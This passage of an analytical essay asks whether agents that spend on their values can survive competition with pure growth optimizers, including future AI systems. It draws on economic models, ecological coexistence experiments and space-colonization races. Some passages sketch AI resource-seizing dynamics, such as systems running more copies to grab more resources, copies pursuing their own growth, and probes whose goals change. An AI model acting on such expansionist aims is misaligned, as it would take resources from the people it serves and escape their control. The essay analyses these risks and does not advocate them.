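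This argument assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or energy, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them, and wages can fall. The baker is in this situation because the baker and the machine both need energy. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

Even where wages hold up, labour's share of income in the model falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. At the higher brain estimate, ten billion people would supply about one part in 10²⁶ of total computing power.

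While automation is incomplete, its effects on wages could be more uneven. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages fall for workers whom AI can replace. They rise for workers whose skills complement AI, because firms need those workers to build and use it.

### Will people pay for the human touch?

Machines can't replace people where customers want a person. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), expects a growing "relational sector" that includes teaching, nursing, hospitality, live performance and crafts. When farming became more productive, Americans spent some of the savings on things other than food. Farm work fell from about 40% of employment in 1900 to less than 2% today, while spending and jobs moved first to manufacturing and then to services. Imas expects AI to cause a similar shift towards human work, since rich households already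 spend proportionally more on things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

Trammell shows how strong this effect could be in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose that a person's satisfaction from *K* units of machine-made goods and *L* units of human work is

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

Human work can add at most a tenth of the value that machine-made goods can. Prices follow the value of one more unit, which is 10e^(−*K*) for machine-made goods and e^(−*L*) for human work. If *L* stays at 1 while *K* rises from 1 to 5 and then to 10, human work's share of spending rises from 9% to 52% and then to 99%, because machine-made goods become so plentiful that another unit is worth almost nothing.

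Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, because people keep inventing new things to buy. In the interview, he imagined a Mongolian long ago predicting that people would get all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted, then spend the rest of their money on singers. In a comment on Imas's essay, he notes that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers. Time also limits demand, because people who spend an evening listening to a human violinist can't spend it on something else. If machines provide something much better, people might not attend the concert even if it were free.

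Imas accepts that labour's share may fall, but argues that human work can remain a substantial part of the economy. This work extends well beyond performance to education, care, hospitality and similar services, which together employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

Experiments give conflicting evidence about how much people value human involvement. Imas describes one in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print if it was human-made, but only 21% if it was AI-generated.

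*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no such preference in a market for computer games. Participants designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, while another AI designed games by sending the same agent a single message. In the first of three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game for at least a minute, and 37 cents for a human-designed one. Professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did. That 0.8-cent gap could easily be due to chance.

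The two results are compatible if people pay for rarity or a connection with the maker, since a stranger's computer game provides neither. Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between maker and buyer might create a preference that a label doesn't. This would favour care over most manufactured goods, since a patient may want a particular nurse who remembers them. But neither experiment tested care or showed what people would pay after decades with machines that were excellent company.

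### Customers need an income too

Human work is a separate resource only if someone who wants it can pay for it. Patel describes a machine economy that builds factories and does research without needing human workers such as baristas. People buy some of its products, so money leaves the human economy, but the machines have no reason to spend any of it there.

A taste for human work can multiply value-rich agents' income from capital, but it can't support them by itself. Suppose people spend 70% of their income on one another's work and 30% on machine-made goods, and machines and their owners buy no human work. If people's only income is wages, each round of spending is 70% of the previous one, and after ten rounds it is less than 3% of the original amount. If people also receive $3 billion a year from capital, their total income settles at 3/0.3 = $10 billion a year, of which $7 billion is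 wages. Halving the income from capital would halve the wages too.

Capital owners who want human goods also face competition from more patient savers. Trammell told Patel that a person who never tires of accumulating capital will eventually own most of it. If that person buys nothing from people, the share of total spending that goes to human work approaches zero. Imas replied that few people want wealth only for its own sake, and that rich industrialists built libraries. Patel answered that the industrialists did so because they were going to die. Imas had no reply to the suggestion that a few exceptions might be enough to produce this outcome.

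### Living on property

Owners of capital don't need wages, and they may need only a little capital to survive. A square metre of solar panel in a sunny place produces about 1 kWh a day, so 2.3 square metres produce as much energy as a person eats. Even if turning electricity into food wasted 95% of it, 46 square metres would be enough. With that many panels, which would fit on a modest roof, the baker whose ten hours of work paid for less than half a day's food could live without wages.

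This also weakens the objection about land and energy. Restrepo argues that even if those resources become scarce enough to reduce wages, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. A person who owns land or energy can share in that rise, but someone with only labour to sell may not.

Ownership can separate resources that are physically identical. If the Moores have a wheat field that the Grants can't enter, the Grants can grow more wheat without reducing the Moores' harvest. The resources that feed the two families don't overlap, although both fields grow the same crop. After setting aside seed and money for repairs, the Moores can spend the rest of every harvest on music. Their harvest doesn't shrink, even as their share of a growing economy does.

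The Moores have to keep the Grants off the field and also refuse to sell it. The Grants can make a new offer to each generation, and if an heir sells and spends the money, the family has only its labour left.

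## Does becoming rare help value-rich agents recover?

The Moores could recover from losing their wheat field if their remaining business earned more as their share of the street fell. Ecologists call this *negative frequency dependence*: a type grows faster when it is rare. Levine and HilleRisLambers found it in plants on Californian serpentine soil. With *positive frequency dependence*, a type grows faster when it is common, so one setback makes the next more likely.

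### How large the advantage must be

Let *x* be the share of all resources that value-rich agents hold, so that optimizers hold 1 − *x*. Suppose that spending on their values lowers value-rich agents' growth by *s* a year, and that rarity adds *b* times the optimizers' share. The value-rich share then changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) × (*b*(1 − *x*) − *s*).

The last bracket is the gap between the two types' growth rates. On the street, *b* might come from customers who are tired of the Grants' bread and will try any other bakery. The more of the street the Grants own, the more of these customers there are for each Moore oven.

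If *s* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.2, then when the Moores have almost no ovens, they grow 15 percentage points a year faster than the Grants. This advantage shrinks as they expand and disappears at 75% of the street, where the gain from rarity, 0.2 × 0.25, equals the 0.05 they lose to music. They fall back to 75% if they start above it. Starting from 1%, they reach half the street after about 41 years.

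In general, the value-rich share settles at 1 − *s*/*b*. With the same spending, the share is 50% when *b* is 0.1 and about 17% when *b* is 0.06. If *b* is below *s*, value-rich agents vanish, because even the full advantage of rarity is less than what they spend.

Now suppose being common helps, so that value-rich agents gain *b* times their own share. The gap becomes *bx* − *s*, which is zero at *x* = *s*/*b*, or 25%. Shares move away from this threshold. At 30%, the value-rich agents grow one percentage point a year faster than the optimizers and eventually take over, while at 20% they grow one point slower and die out.

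Even a large advantage from being rare may preserve an unusual way of doing business without preserving the values of the people who started it. Suppose a third family, the Hales, also bakes for customers who are tired of the Grants, but puts all its profit into growth. The Hales get the same *b* as the Moores but don't pay *s*, so the ratio of the Moores' holdings to the Hales' halves every 14 years, however rare both families are.

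### Yeast that share their sugar

Baker's yeast prefers simple sugars such as glucose, but it can live on table sugar by making invertase, an enzyme that splits table sugar into simpler ones. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a 2013 article in PLOS Biology, a cell captures only about 1% of the simple sugar it produces this way, and the rest drifts away to other cells. In 2009, Jeff Gore and colleagues mixed cells that made invertase with "cheats" that avoided the burden of making it. In most cases, the two strains reached a balance in which both survived.

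The 1% of its sugar that each cooperator keeps can explain how cooperators recover. Suppose growth rises with the square root of the sugar a cell gets, and making invertase lowers growth by 2% of the maximum rate, which cells reach when sugar is most plentiful. When almost every cell cheats, there is hardly any sugar, and a cooperator's private 1% adds 10% of the maximum rate. When half the cells cooperate, it adds only 0.7%. The gain equals the 2% loss when about 6% of cells cooperate. If growth rose in direct proportion to sugar, the private 1% would always add 1%, which is less than the loss, and the cooperators would disappear.

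The cooperators recover because the invertase they make helps feed them. A month by the sea doesn't help the Moores' business grow, but some of their other spending might. If they pay for street lamps out of public spirit, and the only lamp on a dark street is outside their shop, it brings them customers. But the Grants would also buy a lamp if the street were dark enough to make one profitable. Unlike the laboratory cheats, which couldn't start making invertase when it became advantageous, a pure optimizer can cooperate whenever cooperation raises its growth.

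The laboratory mixture may also be unusual. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 wild strains and found that all made invertase. They suggest that differences in invertase genes may reflect the local supply of table sugar rather than cheating.

Coexistence can also make a whole population more fragile. Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment* describes a later study in which Sanchez and Gore suddenly diluted stable yeast populations. All the cooperator-only populations survived, but just one of six mixed populations did. Value-rich agents who can recover after becoming rare in ordinary times might therefore still disappear, along with their rivals, in a crisis they could have survived alone.

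### Rock, paper, scissors

Rarity can also help when no competitor is best against all the others. A team of biologists tested this in 2002 with three strains of *E. coli*. One strain made a toxin, the second was sensitive to it and the third was resistant. The toxin-maker killed the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the toxin-maker. If any strain became common, the strain that beat it had many competitors it could displace.

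The team grew all three strains together for a week (about 66 generations), moving a sample to fresh food every day. On plates where each transfer preserved the bacteria's positions, patches of the strains chased one another across the surface and all three remained abundant. In shaken flasks, the toxin-maker and the sensitive strain fell too low to detect, leaving the resistant strain. The same happened on plates where the team scrambled the positions at each transfer. Mixing exposed all the sensitive bacteria to the toxin at once, and the resistant strain then had only the slower-growing toxin-maker to beat.

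In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020) engineered three *E. coli* strains. Each strain killed one of the others, was immune to that victim's toxin, and could be killed by the third. In pairs on a plate, the strain with the strongest toxin eliminated its victim before day 5, the middle one took until day 6, and the weakest took until day 7. The team stopped after a week, partly because many sensitive bacteria had mutated into resistant ones, and doubted that this was long enough to show lasting coexistence.

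Liao and colleagues put all three strains on plates at five densities, and the strain with the weakest toxin took over four of the five plates. On the fifth, all three lasted the full 30 days because a small patch of one strain happened to escape. The strongest strain usually destroyed the middle one, which was the only strain that could kill the weakest, and the weakest then slowly defeated the strongest. The strain with the weakest toxin won again when the researchers reversed which strain killed which.

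Even the weakest strain could kill one of its rivals, so this might encourage poor fighters only if they can beat at least one kind of optimizer. Value-rich agents who lose to every kind have no place in such a cycle. The others could still lose their place to an optimizer that played the same part without spending resources on music.

Living on a surface doesn't guarantee coexistence either. In *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, a droplet containing equal numbers of toxin-making, sensitive and resistant bacteria spread outward. The sensitive strain died out even though the three strains formed a cycle.

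*Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* reports that cycles of this kind seem rare in animals but are widespread among microbes. It suggests that they evolve more easily in microbes because microbes have large populations and mutate often. Trillions of AI systems that copied and altered themselves would share both features, so cycles might be more common among them than among firms or states.

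### Enemies of whatever is common

Specialised enemies can give rare species an advantage without any cycle. An insect that eats only one species of tree multiplies where that tree is common, and then kills more of the tree's seedlings. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* explains that a rare species has an advantage because its enemies are rare as well. The Janzen–Connell hypothesis is that this effect explains why tropical forests contain so many kinds of tree.

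*Latitudinal patterns in stabilizing density dependence of forest communities* (Hülsmann, Chisholm and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this idea with records of young tree deaths in 23 forests. The study compared trees with different numbers of neighbours from their own species, while holding total crowding constant. At all but one site, own-species neighbours raised the average death rate more than other neighbours did. A young tree's annual risk of death rose by an average of 6.64% when the density of its own species went from fairly low to fairly high, which would turn a risk of 2% into about 2.13%.

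This effect was no stronger on average in the tropics than in cooler forests, contrary to the hypothesis. It also varied greatly between species, and at most sites the variation exceeded the limit that theory suggests for stable coexistence. Too much variation is a problem because a species with few enemies may spread while enemies hold back its neighbours. The records also don't show whether insects, disease or something else caused the deaths they count.

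Computer viruses could play the same role among AI systems as the insects. Suppose it costs a criminal $1 million to find a flaw in a program, and each machine running that program yields $100. Attacking the program pays only if more than 10,000 machines run it. If pure optimizers all ran the best available program, they would be a tempting target, and value-rich agents who used a rare one would be safer. But the optimizers could also buy a few different programs, and would do so once their losses exceeded the cost of the extra variety.

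Something similar happens to investment strategies. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) treats a strategy as a species and the money invested in it as its population. Investors who follow the same strategy try to buy the same assets at the same time, which raises the price they pay. Returns fall as more money is invested, which limits how much the strategy can support.

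*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2020) models a market with three strategies. Value investors look for underpriced assets, trend followers buy what has been rising, and noise traders buy and sell more or less at random. All three earn the same return at a certain division of wealth, in which noise traders hold 42%.

However, an investor's strategy is weak evidence of what the investor wants. An orchestra's endowment could follow trends, and so could a pure optimizer. An optimizer could even divide its money among all three strategies, so a market could contain all of them without having any value-rich investors.

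### Traders who save more when they are rare

In Blume and Easley's theorem, the market eliminates the less accurate of two equally patient traders. Their model assumes preferences in which one number determines two attitudes. Risk aversion, γ, measures how much a person dislikes gambles, and the *intertemporal elasticity of substitution*, ψ, measures how readily a person postpones consumption when saving earns a higher return. These preferences require γ = 1/ψ, so anyone who strongly dislikes gambles must also be reluctant to postpone consumption. *Recursive preferences* allow the two attitudes to vary separately.

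Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, found that traders with more and less accurate beliefs can coexist over broad ranges of plausible parameter values when risk aversion is greater than the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (1/ψ). In some cases the less accurate trader takes over.

Suppose that one trader is right about how fast the economy grows on average, while another always overestimates it by half a percentage point a year. Otherwise their preferences are identical, with a ψ of about 1.5 and a γ of 5, and the economy's growth typically varies by about two percentage points from year to year. The formulas in QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* give the following effects on the rare trader's growth, relative to the other's, in percentage points a year:

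| | Optimist is rare | Accurate trader is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Risk premium | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Volatility | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Saving | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Total | +0.83 | +0.79 |

Whichever trader is rare grows faster because the common one sets the prices, so both meet the invasion criterion. When accurate traders own nearly everything, risky assets pay a premium over safe ones, and the optimist borrows to hold 3.5 times her wealth in them, so she earns that premium on a larger investment. When optimists own nearly everything, they bid risky assets up so far that safe ones return more on average, and the accurate trader profits by betting against the overpriced assets.

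Volatility slows long-run growth for both of them. Someone who gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero but ends up with 75% of the original money. Large bets therefore slow growth even when they are fair, and traders with little risk aversion make the largest bets.

The saving effect depends on ψ. When ψ is above 1, a trader who expects better returns saves more. The rare optimist thinks the market has priced risky assets too low, so she expects very high returns and saves more, which partly makes up for her mistaken beliefs. In a 2013 draft of the paper, Borovička says a rare trader can "outsave" extinction in this way. The effect disappears when ψ is exactly 1 and reverses when ψ is below 1, though the other two effects can still be enough for survival.

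A γ above 1/ψ makes coexistence possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the example, 1/ψ is about 0.67, but QuantEcon calculates that both traders survive only if γ is between about 1.47 and 10.7. Above that range, the optimist takes over. Between about 0.39 and 1.47, the accurate trader does. Below 0.39, whichever trader gets far enough ahead wins, as with the 25% threshold, because a trader who has lost money makes riskier bets and tends to lose more. *Survival in speculative markets* (Dindo, 2019) also found that differing beliefs can persist under recursive preferences, and that a trader with correct beliefs can disappear.

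None of this protects spending on art. The two traders are equally patient and have the same goal, consumption. They coexist because they disagree about the future, so the rare one sees bargains that the other doesn't. If the Moores and the Grants make the same forecasts, they see no such bargains, and the Moores still spend more. Nobody can outsave a pure optimizer either, because it already saves everything. If its forecasts are accurate, it can also choose the investments with the highest long-run growth, so a rare trader has no mistake to profit from.

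Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey proposed a condition in 1984 that is closer to the Moores' problem, and Borovička's draft mentions it as a parallel to his own result. In Lucas and Stokey's model, people discount the future less as they become poorer. Poor people therefore save more and rich people spend more, so neither group ends up with everything. The Moores could follow half of this rule by cutting their spending on music as their share fell.

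Suppose that spending makes value-rich agents grow one percentage point a year slower than pure optimizers when they own half the street, and that this gap shrinks in proportion to their share. Their share would take about 5,100 years to fall from a half to a hundredth, compared with about 460 years if the gap stayed at one point. But they would never regain any of the share they lost, because a pure optimizer doesn't start spending when it becomes rich.

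### What could play this role among agents

Rarity would help value-rich agents directly if optimizers fought mainly one another. Suppose that when optimizers own nearly everything, their fighting reduces their own annual growth by 12 percentage points and that of value-rich agents, through stray damage, by 4 points, and that both losses shrink in proportion to the optimizers' share. Then *b* is 0.08, and value-rich agents who give up 5 points of growth settle at about 38% of all resources. Unlike the advantage in the market for unusual bread, this one would not go to every rare competitor, because a rare optimizer that joined the fighting would suffer from it too.

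But the optimizers would have good reason to stop fighting one another. If a truce halved all the damage, *b* would fall to 0.04 and the value-rich agents would vanish. Copies that counted one another's growth as their own might never fight at all. Optimizers might also decide that value-rich agents were easier targets than other optimizers. If so, *b* could become negative, and being surrounded by optimizers would put value-rich agents at a further disadvantage.

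In the keynote on competing AI systems, Millidge relies on a more general form of frequency dependence. When one species does very well, others gain by specialising in countering it. Its lead then shrinks, which also helps species with unrelated strategies. Value-rich agents might benefit in this way from a contest between two kinds of optimizer that they take no part in. They would need a strategy that neither side was trying to counter, and the benefit would have to exceed *s*.

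Trade could help too, since the price of a service rises when few people provide it. If optimizers needed honest trustees, as the widow with the bonds did, the last few could charge a lot, but no more than the inspections or deposits that could replace them would cost. Millidge observes that agents with a single goal, such as paperclips or staplers, have much less to trade with each other than people, who want many things. A pure optimizer buys only what speeds its growth, so the Moores would have to sell it something that helps it grow and keep the concerts for themselves.

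A small agent gains proportionally more from a windfall of fixed value. A recipe worth $10,000 adds 10% to a business worth $100,000 but only 0.1% to one worth $10 million. If the Moores could think of one such recipe a year however small they became, they would recover from almost any loss. But the Hales could do the same with a bakery of the same size, and the Grants could employ enough cooks to find a thousand recipes a year.

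### When size helps

Many advantages go to whoever is already large. Suppose a better oven costs $10 million to design. That is $1,000 per oven for the Grants, who have 10,000 ovens, but $100,000 per oven for the Moores, who have 100. *Network effects* also favor the large. A payment system that nearly every shop accepts is more useful than one that few accept, so more people join it, which makes it more useful still.

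These advantages can outweigh a real benefit of rarity. Suppose that *b* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.05, as before, and that each type's growth rate also rises by *c* times its own share. When value-rich agents are very rare, their growth rate minus the optimizers' is *b* − *c* − *s*. They can recover only if *c* is below 0.15, because the gain from rarity has to exceed the growth they give up for music plus the optimizers' advantage of scale. If *c* is 0.16, they die out whenever their share falls below about 8%.

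Being small matters less when somebody sells the benefits of scale. If an independent manufacturer designs the oven and sells it to everyone, the Moores can pay about the same price as the Grants. They lose that option if the Grants buy the manufacturer and refuse to supply them.

Large organisations can also be hard to coordinate, which Millidge argues is the main reason empires stopped growing. A pharaoh who wanted more land had to rely on generals who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI system could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, which might remove this limit on size. In the comments on the talk, Byrnes described "zombie dynamics", in which a system that gets more chips runs more copies of itself, which go after more resources.

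Some limits would remain. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a mind spread over several light-minutes would need minutes to combine the work of its parts. Millidge also expects some copies to start reproducing for their own benefit, as cancer cells do. Neither problem clearly helps value-rich agents, because each might only split one large optimizer into many smaller ones.

Positive frequency dependence could instead protect value-rich agents who are already common. People who want more than growth own nearly everything today, so a pure optimizer would start out rare. In the reversed model with the 25% threshold, a lone optimizer among value-rich agents grows 15 percentage points a year more slowly than they do. The protection fails if the newcomer can use what the majority has built. For example, an optimizer that joins the existing payment system benefits from that system's size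 from the first day.

### Optimizers that learn the counter-strategy

Unlike bacteria, an intelligent optimizer can study a strategy that beats it and look for a counter. Evidence from games suggests that skill weakens rock-paper-scissors advantages. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proposes that, in many games people play, differences in style can create cycles among players of similar skill, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. These cycles are largest among players of modest skill and nearly disappear among the strongest, where the result depends mostly on skill.

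The argument is partly about why people enjoy these games, since a game nobody could get better at would soon become dull. Markets and wars didn't have to be enjoyable to survive, so they might contain more cycles at the top.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied Core War, a contest in which programs share one computer memory and each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. The researchers used language models to evolve new programs, testing each against all the earlier winners. Separate runs produced programs that behaved more and more alike and did well against opponents in general. Under this kind of selection, a trick that works only against one common opponent loses much of its value.

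An optimizer may not even need to find the best reply. Anyone who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random, with equal probability, can't be beaten on average. Similarly, an optimizer could own some businesses that attacked rivals, some that invested in defence and some that did neither, and shift money between them as conditions changed. The *E. coli* strains could persist as a cycle partly because each was stuck in its own role, although some mutants had begun to change theirs by the end of the week.

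Because copying takes time, a value-rich agent could survive by continually innovating. If a new loaf adds five percentage points to the Moores' growth until the Grants can bake it, and the Moores always have one loaf that the Grants haven't worked out, the Moores can sustain an *s* of almost 0.05 indefinitely. Staying one loaf ahead might be possible if the Grants need two years to copy a recipe, but if they can copy it the same day, the Moores would need a new one every day.

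## What happens when there is open territory to expand into?

Agents that can expand into unclaimed territory don't need to keep innovating, just as a bakery that can always open on a street with no bakery doesn't need to keep inventing loaves. While such territory lasts, value-rich agents and pure optimizers compete mainly over who reaches it first. Outer space offers the largest supply, and whether value-rich agents can coexist with pure optimizers there depends on how much their values slow them down and whether they can keep what they reach.

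### Hanson's race

Hanson models settlement as a series of hops between oases, places such as stars where resources are concentrated. A seed, perhaps a small robotic probe, lands at an empty oasis and builds a colony, which grows for a while and then launches its own seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because no one can enforce a claim to an unreached oasis.

Settlers choose which oases to aim for, how long to grow before launching, how many seeds to send, and how fast, how far and how well protected those seeds fly. Staying longer pays for more seeds but delays them. If a colony has resources *R*, each seed costs *C*, and *A* seeds must leave for one to arrive, the average number of new colonies it founds is

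*G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*).

At the very front, selection pushes *G* down to 1. If *G* were higher, some settlers could launch a little sooner, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of everyone else. So if a frontier colony launches 1,000 seeds, on average 999 fail.

Suppose that some frontier colonies spend a tenth of their resources on concert halls, so each sends out 900 seeds instead of 1,000. If each colony then founds 0.9 new ones on average, after 50 generations their number falls to about 0.5% of what it was. They could instead wait at each stop to make up the missing tenth, which would take about 10.5 years if resources grow at 1% a year. If a generation lasts 1,000 years, they would be a generation behind after about 95 stops. In both cases, settlers who build no concert halls end up holding the frontier.

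These settlers have no reason to care what happens to an oasis after their seeds leave, so they use up whatever supports fast growth. They will also use a lot of resources to help a seed survive the trip. When the risk of destruction is the same in every light-year, a million seeds with twice the protection can be worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. Colonists who fall behind the front will keep chasing it if they keep their ancestors' preferences, even though they could build something lasting instead. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

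Hanson allows for a second, slower wave of settlers who use resources that grow too slowly to interest the first wave. A wave at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half as much space, because volume grows with the cube of distance. In 1998, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions and not in their interiors. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long.

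Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) gave more attention to colonists who stop chasing the front. If a launch doesn't use up all of a colony's capital, the colonists who remain can develop their oasis and resettle deserted ones nearby. A lineage can divert a tiny fraction of its resources this way, far behind the front, and still stay competitive at the front for a long time. Selection against such colonists is therefore weak, and they could do almost anything with their territory. Hanson gave the whole scenario at least a 5% chance of describing at least 5% of our descendants.

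### Values as cargo

Carl Shulman's case for spreading first and building good societies afterwards starts from how little storage the instructions for the second step would need. A self-replicating probe already needs star maps, factory designs and an AI system to guide it, which together might take up many billions of gigabytes. An instruction to create happy lives once the race is over might add a billionth to that. It could be even shorter if it only told the probe to obey later messages.

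Data storage is also a small part of a probe that carries engines, fuel and shielding. Shulman therefore suggests that the order might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, the value-rich probes would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would make a much bigger difference.

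In endless space, even this penalty would eventually let a faster civilization begin to surround a slower one. If the two started 10 light-years apart, this could happen after ten trillion light-years of travel, when the lag equaled the distance between them. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, putting most of them out of reach. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the limit at about 15 billion light-years, even for travel at the speed of light. At that distance, the slower civilization would be less than six days behind.

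Hanson's argument also assumes that values change over time, and Shulman expects digital minds to change much less than animals do. Machines can compare several copies of an instruction and correct the odd one out. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, a majority vote among three independent copies goes wrong there about three times in a trillion.

Value-rich settlers would still burn some resources to expand faster. They gain from dismantling one star system if it wins them two that a rival would otherwise have taken. As space fills up, there is less to win, and they can't expand further from the last systems they reach. They can then stop and spend what they hold on good lives. A pure optimizer stranded behind the front would go on dismantling whole systems for a tiny chance of getting one more seed to the front.

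Hanson largely agreed with Shulman. He replied that settlers who controlled much of the initial frontier could end up with much of whatever nobody had burned, if they first competed as aggressively as everyone else. He warned that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought it would be easier to program that much patience into a probe than to find a person who had it.

Another critic pointed out that the plan fails if probes with altered goals outrun the others, if settlers can't defend what they hold, or if nobody gives the probes good goals to begin with. Shulman replied to the last point that the first launches would require mobilizing huge resources, and that few people would support machines that only multiplied.

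The objection about altered goals is harder to dismiss, because voting among copies catches accidental errors but doesn't stop an intelligent settler from changing its mind. The risk grows with the number of generations. Suppose one colony in a million comes to want growth for its own sake. If settlers cross ten billion light-years in hops of 10,000 light-years, they go through a million generations, and about 63% of lineages change at least once. If they need only three hops, about three lineages in a million change.

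Hanson and Sandberg make opposite assumptions about how far a single voyage can reach. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. Sandberg builds on an earlier plan in which one solar system sends probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and each galaxy's first settlers then spread to its stars. Under that plan, selection has few generations to act on.

### How much speed can waste buy?

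Pure optimizers might still travel faster by burning resources that others would rather keep. Near the speed of light, however, each increase in speed takes far more energy than the last. The energy needed to launch a mass *m* is (γ − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light and γ grows without limit as the probe's speed approaches *c*. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a voyage of a billion light-years looks like this:

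| γ | Speed (share of light speed) | Energy compared with γ = 2 | Arrival after a light signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6% | 1 | 155 million years |
| 10 | 99.5% | 9 | 5 million years |
| 100 | 99.995% | 99 | 50,000 years |

Damage from the thin gas between stars also limits a probe's speed. At high speed, the gas hits the probe like a beam of high-energy protons, and Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor (γ) of about 12. A long, thin probe could go faster.

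Sandberg concludes that settlers don't need to waste much of the universe to cross it quickly. One solar system can supply the energy for a launch at a Lorentz factor (γ) of 2, and a launch at a γ of 100 million would take about 100 million times as much. That would use up around 100 million of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe, or one in a hundred trillion.

But a small lead can decide a race in which the first to arrive keeps everything. Sandberg shows that if two groups set out from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the richer group wins every target, because it can match each of its rival's probes with a slightly faster one. The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a few good targets, but the richer group can do the same if it finds out. Extra resources stop adding speed only when both groups reach a physical speed limit. Even then,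 the richer group can send more probes, each with some chance of arriving first.

Value-rich agents could therefore lose nearly everything to pure optimizers simply because the optimizers started out richer. This danger is separate from the burden of their values, and pure optimizers would face it equally if value-rich agents started out richer. At present, value-rich agents have the advantage, since a pure optimizer would start out with very little.

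Patience can also overcome a disadvantage in resources. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system sends probes straight to a target 200 light-years away, and they arrive in 240 years. The group with the other 20% would need about 360 years if it also went straight there, but it can arrive in 214 if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch. To win, it must spend between 7 and 40 years gathering resources. The richer group loses only because it neglected the nearby stars, which it could have claimed first.

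Stopping to reflect could hurt value-rich agents more than carrying their values does. A ten-year pause before launch puts them ten light-years behind, which is a thousand times the lag that Shulman estimated for ten billion light-years. Faster probes may make up for some of this delay. Over a billion light-years, a gain of about a billionth of light speed offsets a year's wait, so settlers lose little by reflecting while their technology is still improving. Once it stops improving, they would do better to launch first and send their conclusions after the probes.

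### Fast colonists and strong competitors

In nature, the species that reaches a new place first is often not the one that keeps it. Ecologists call this the *competition–colonization trade-off*. A weaker competitor can persist if it is better at reaching vacant sites. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* uses a standard model of this, which for two species and no arrivals from outside is

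d*p*₁/d*t* = *c*₁*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) − *mp*₁

d*p*₂/d*t* = *c*₂*p*₂(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂) − *mp*₂ − *c*₁*p*₁*p*₂.

Here *p* is the share of sites that a species occupies, *c* is how fast it colonizes, and *m* is the rate at which occupants die and leave sites vacant. Species 1 takes over any site it reaches, including those that species 2 occupies.

Suppose that the Grants can force the Moores out of any shop but are slow to open new ones. A tenth of all shops close each year (*m* = 0.1), and the colonization rate is 0.2 for the Grants (*c*₁) and 0.8 for the Moores (*c*₂). The Grants settle at half the sites and the Moores at a quarter, and a quarter are vacant at any time. The Moores can recover when rare only if *c*₂ exceeds *c*₁²/*m*, which is 0.4 here. If their colonization rate were 0.3, they would disappear.

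The laboratory study *Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities* found that the bacterium *E. coli* spread quickly while *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* competed better, and that the two coexisted in a patchy environment. It is much harder to tell how common this mechanism is in the wild. Hastings, McCann and Gellner (2025), in *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies*, prove that for any observed mix of species and any assumed ranking of competitors, some set of colonization rates will reproduce that mix. A good fit to field data is therefore weak evidence that the trade-off is what causes species to coexist.

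The trade-off gives value-rich settlers little long-term protection. The Moores survive by moving into vacant sites, and as *m* approaches zero, the colonization rate they need rises without limit. If settled stars never fall vacant, a group that can't hold its ground eventually runs out of places to settle. A species that is good at both colonizing and holding ground also escapes the trade-off, and according to the paper on introduced species, it can drive others extinct. A pure optimizer might manage this by sending light, fast seeds that build strong defenses once they arrive.

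*Expansion, Exploitation and Extinction* models builders, which put some effort into maintaining their habitat, and exploiters, which put all their effort into spreading. Exploiters always drive out builders if the landscape is never damaged, but when patches of habitat keep getting destroyed, a population needs to do some building to last. Value-rich settlers would benefit if what they built for its own sake also kept their habitat usable, but a far-sighted optimizer would do that much building too.

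*Colonization process determines species diversity via competitive quasi‐exclusion* explains that models of this kind assume a superior competitor immediately defeats an inferior one when they meet. If occupants could hold their sites with little effort, the first to arrive would keep them, and the Grants would gain nothing from their strength in a fight.

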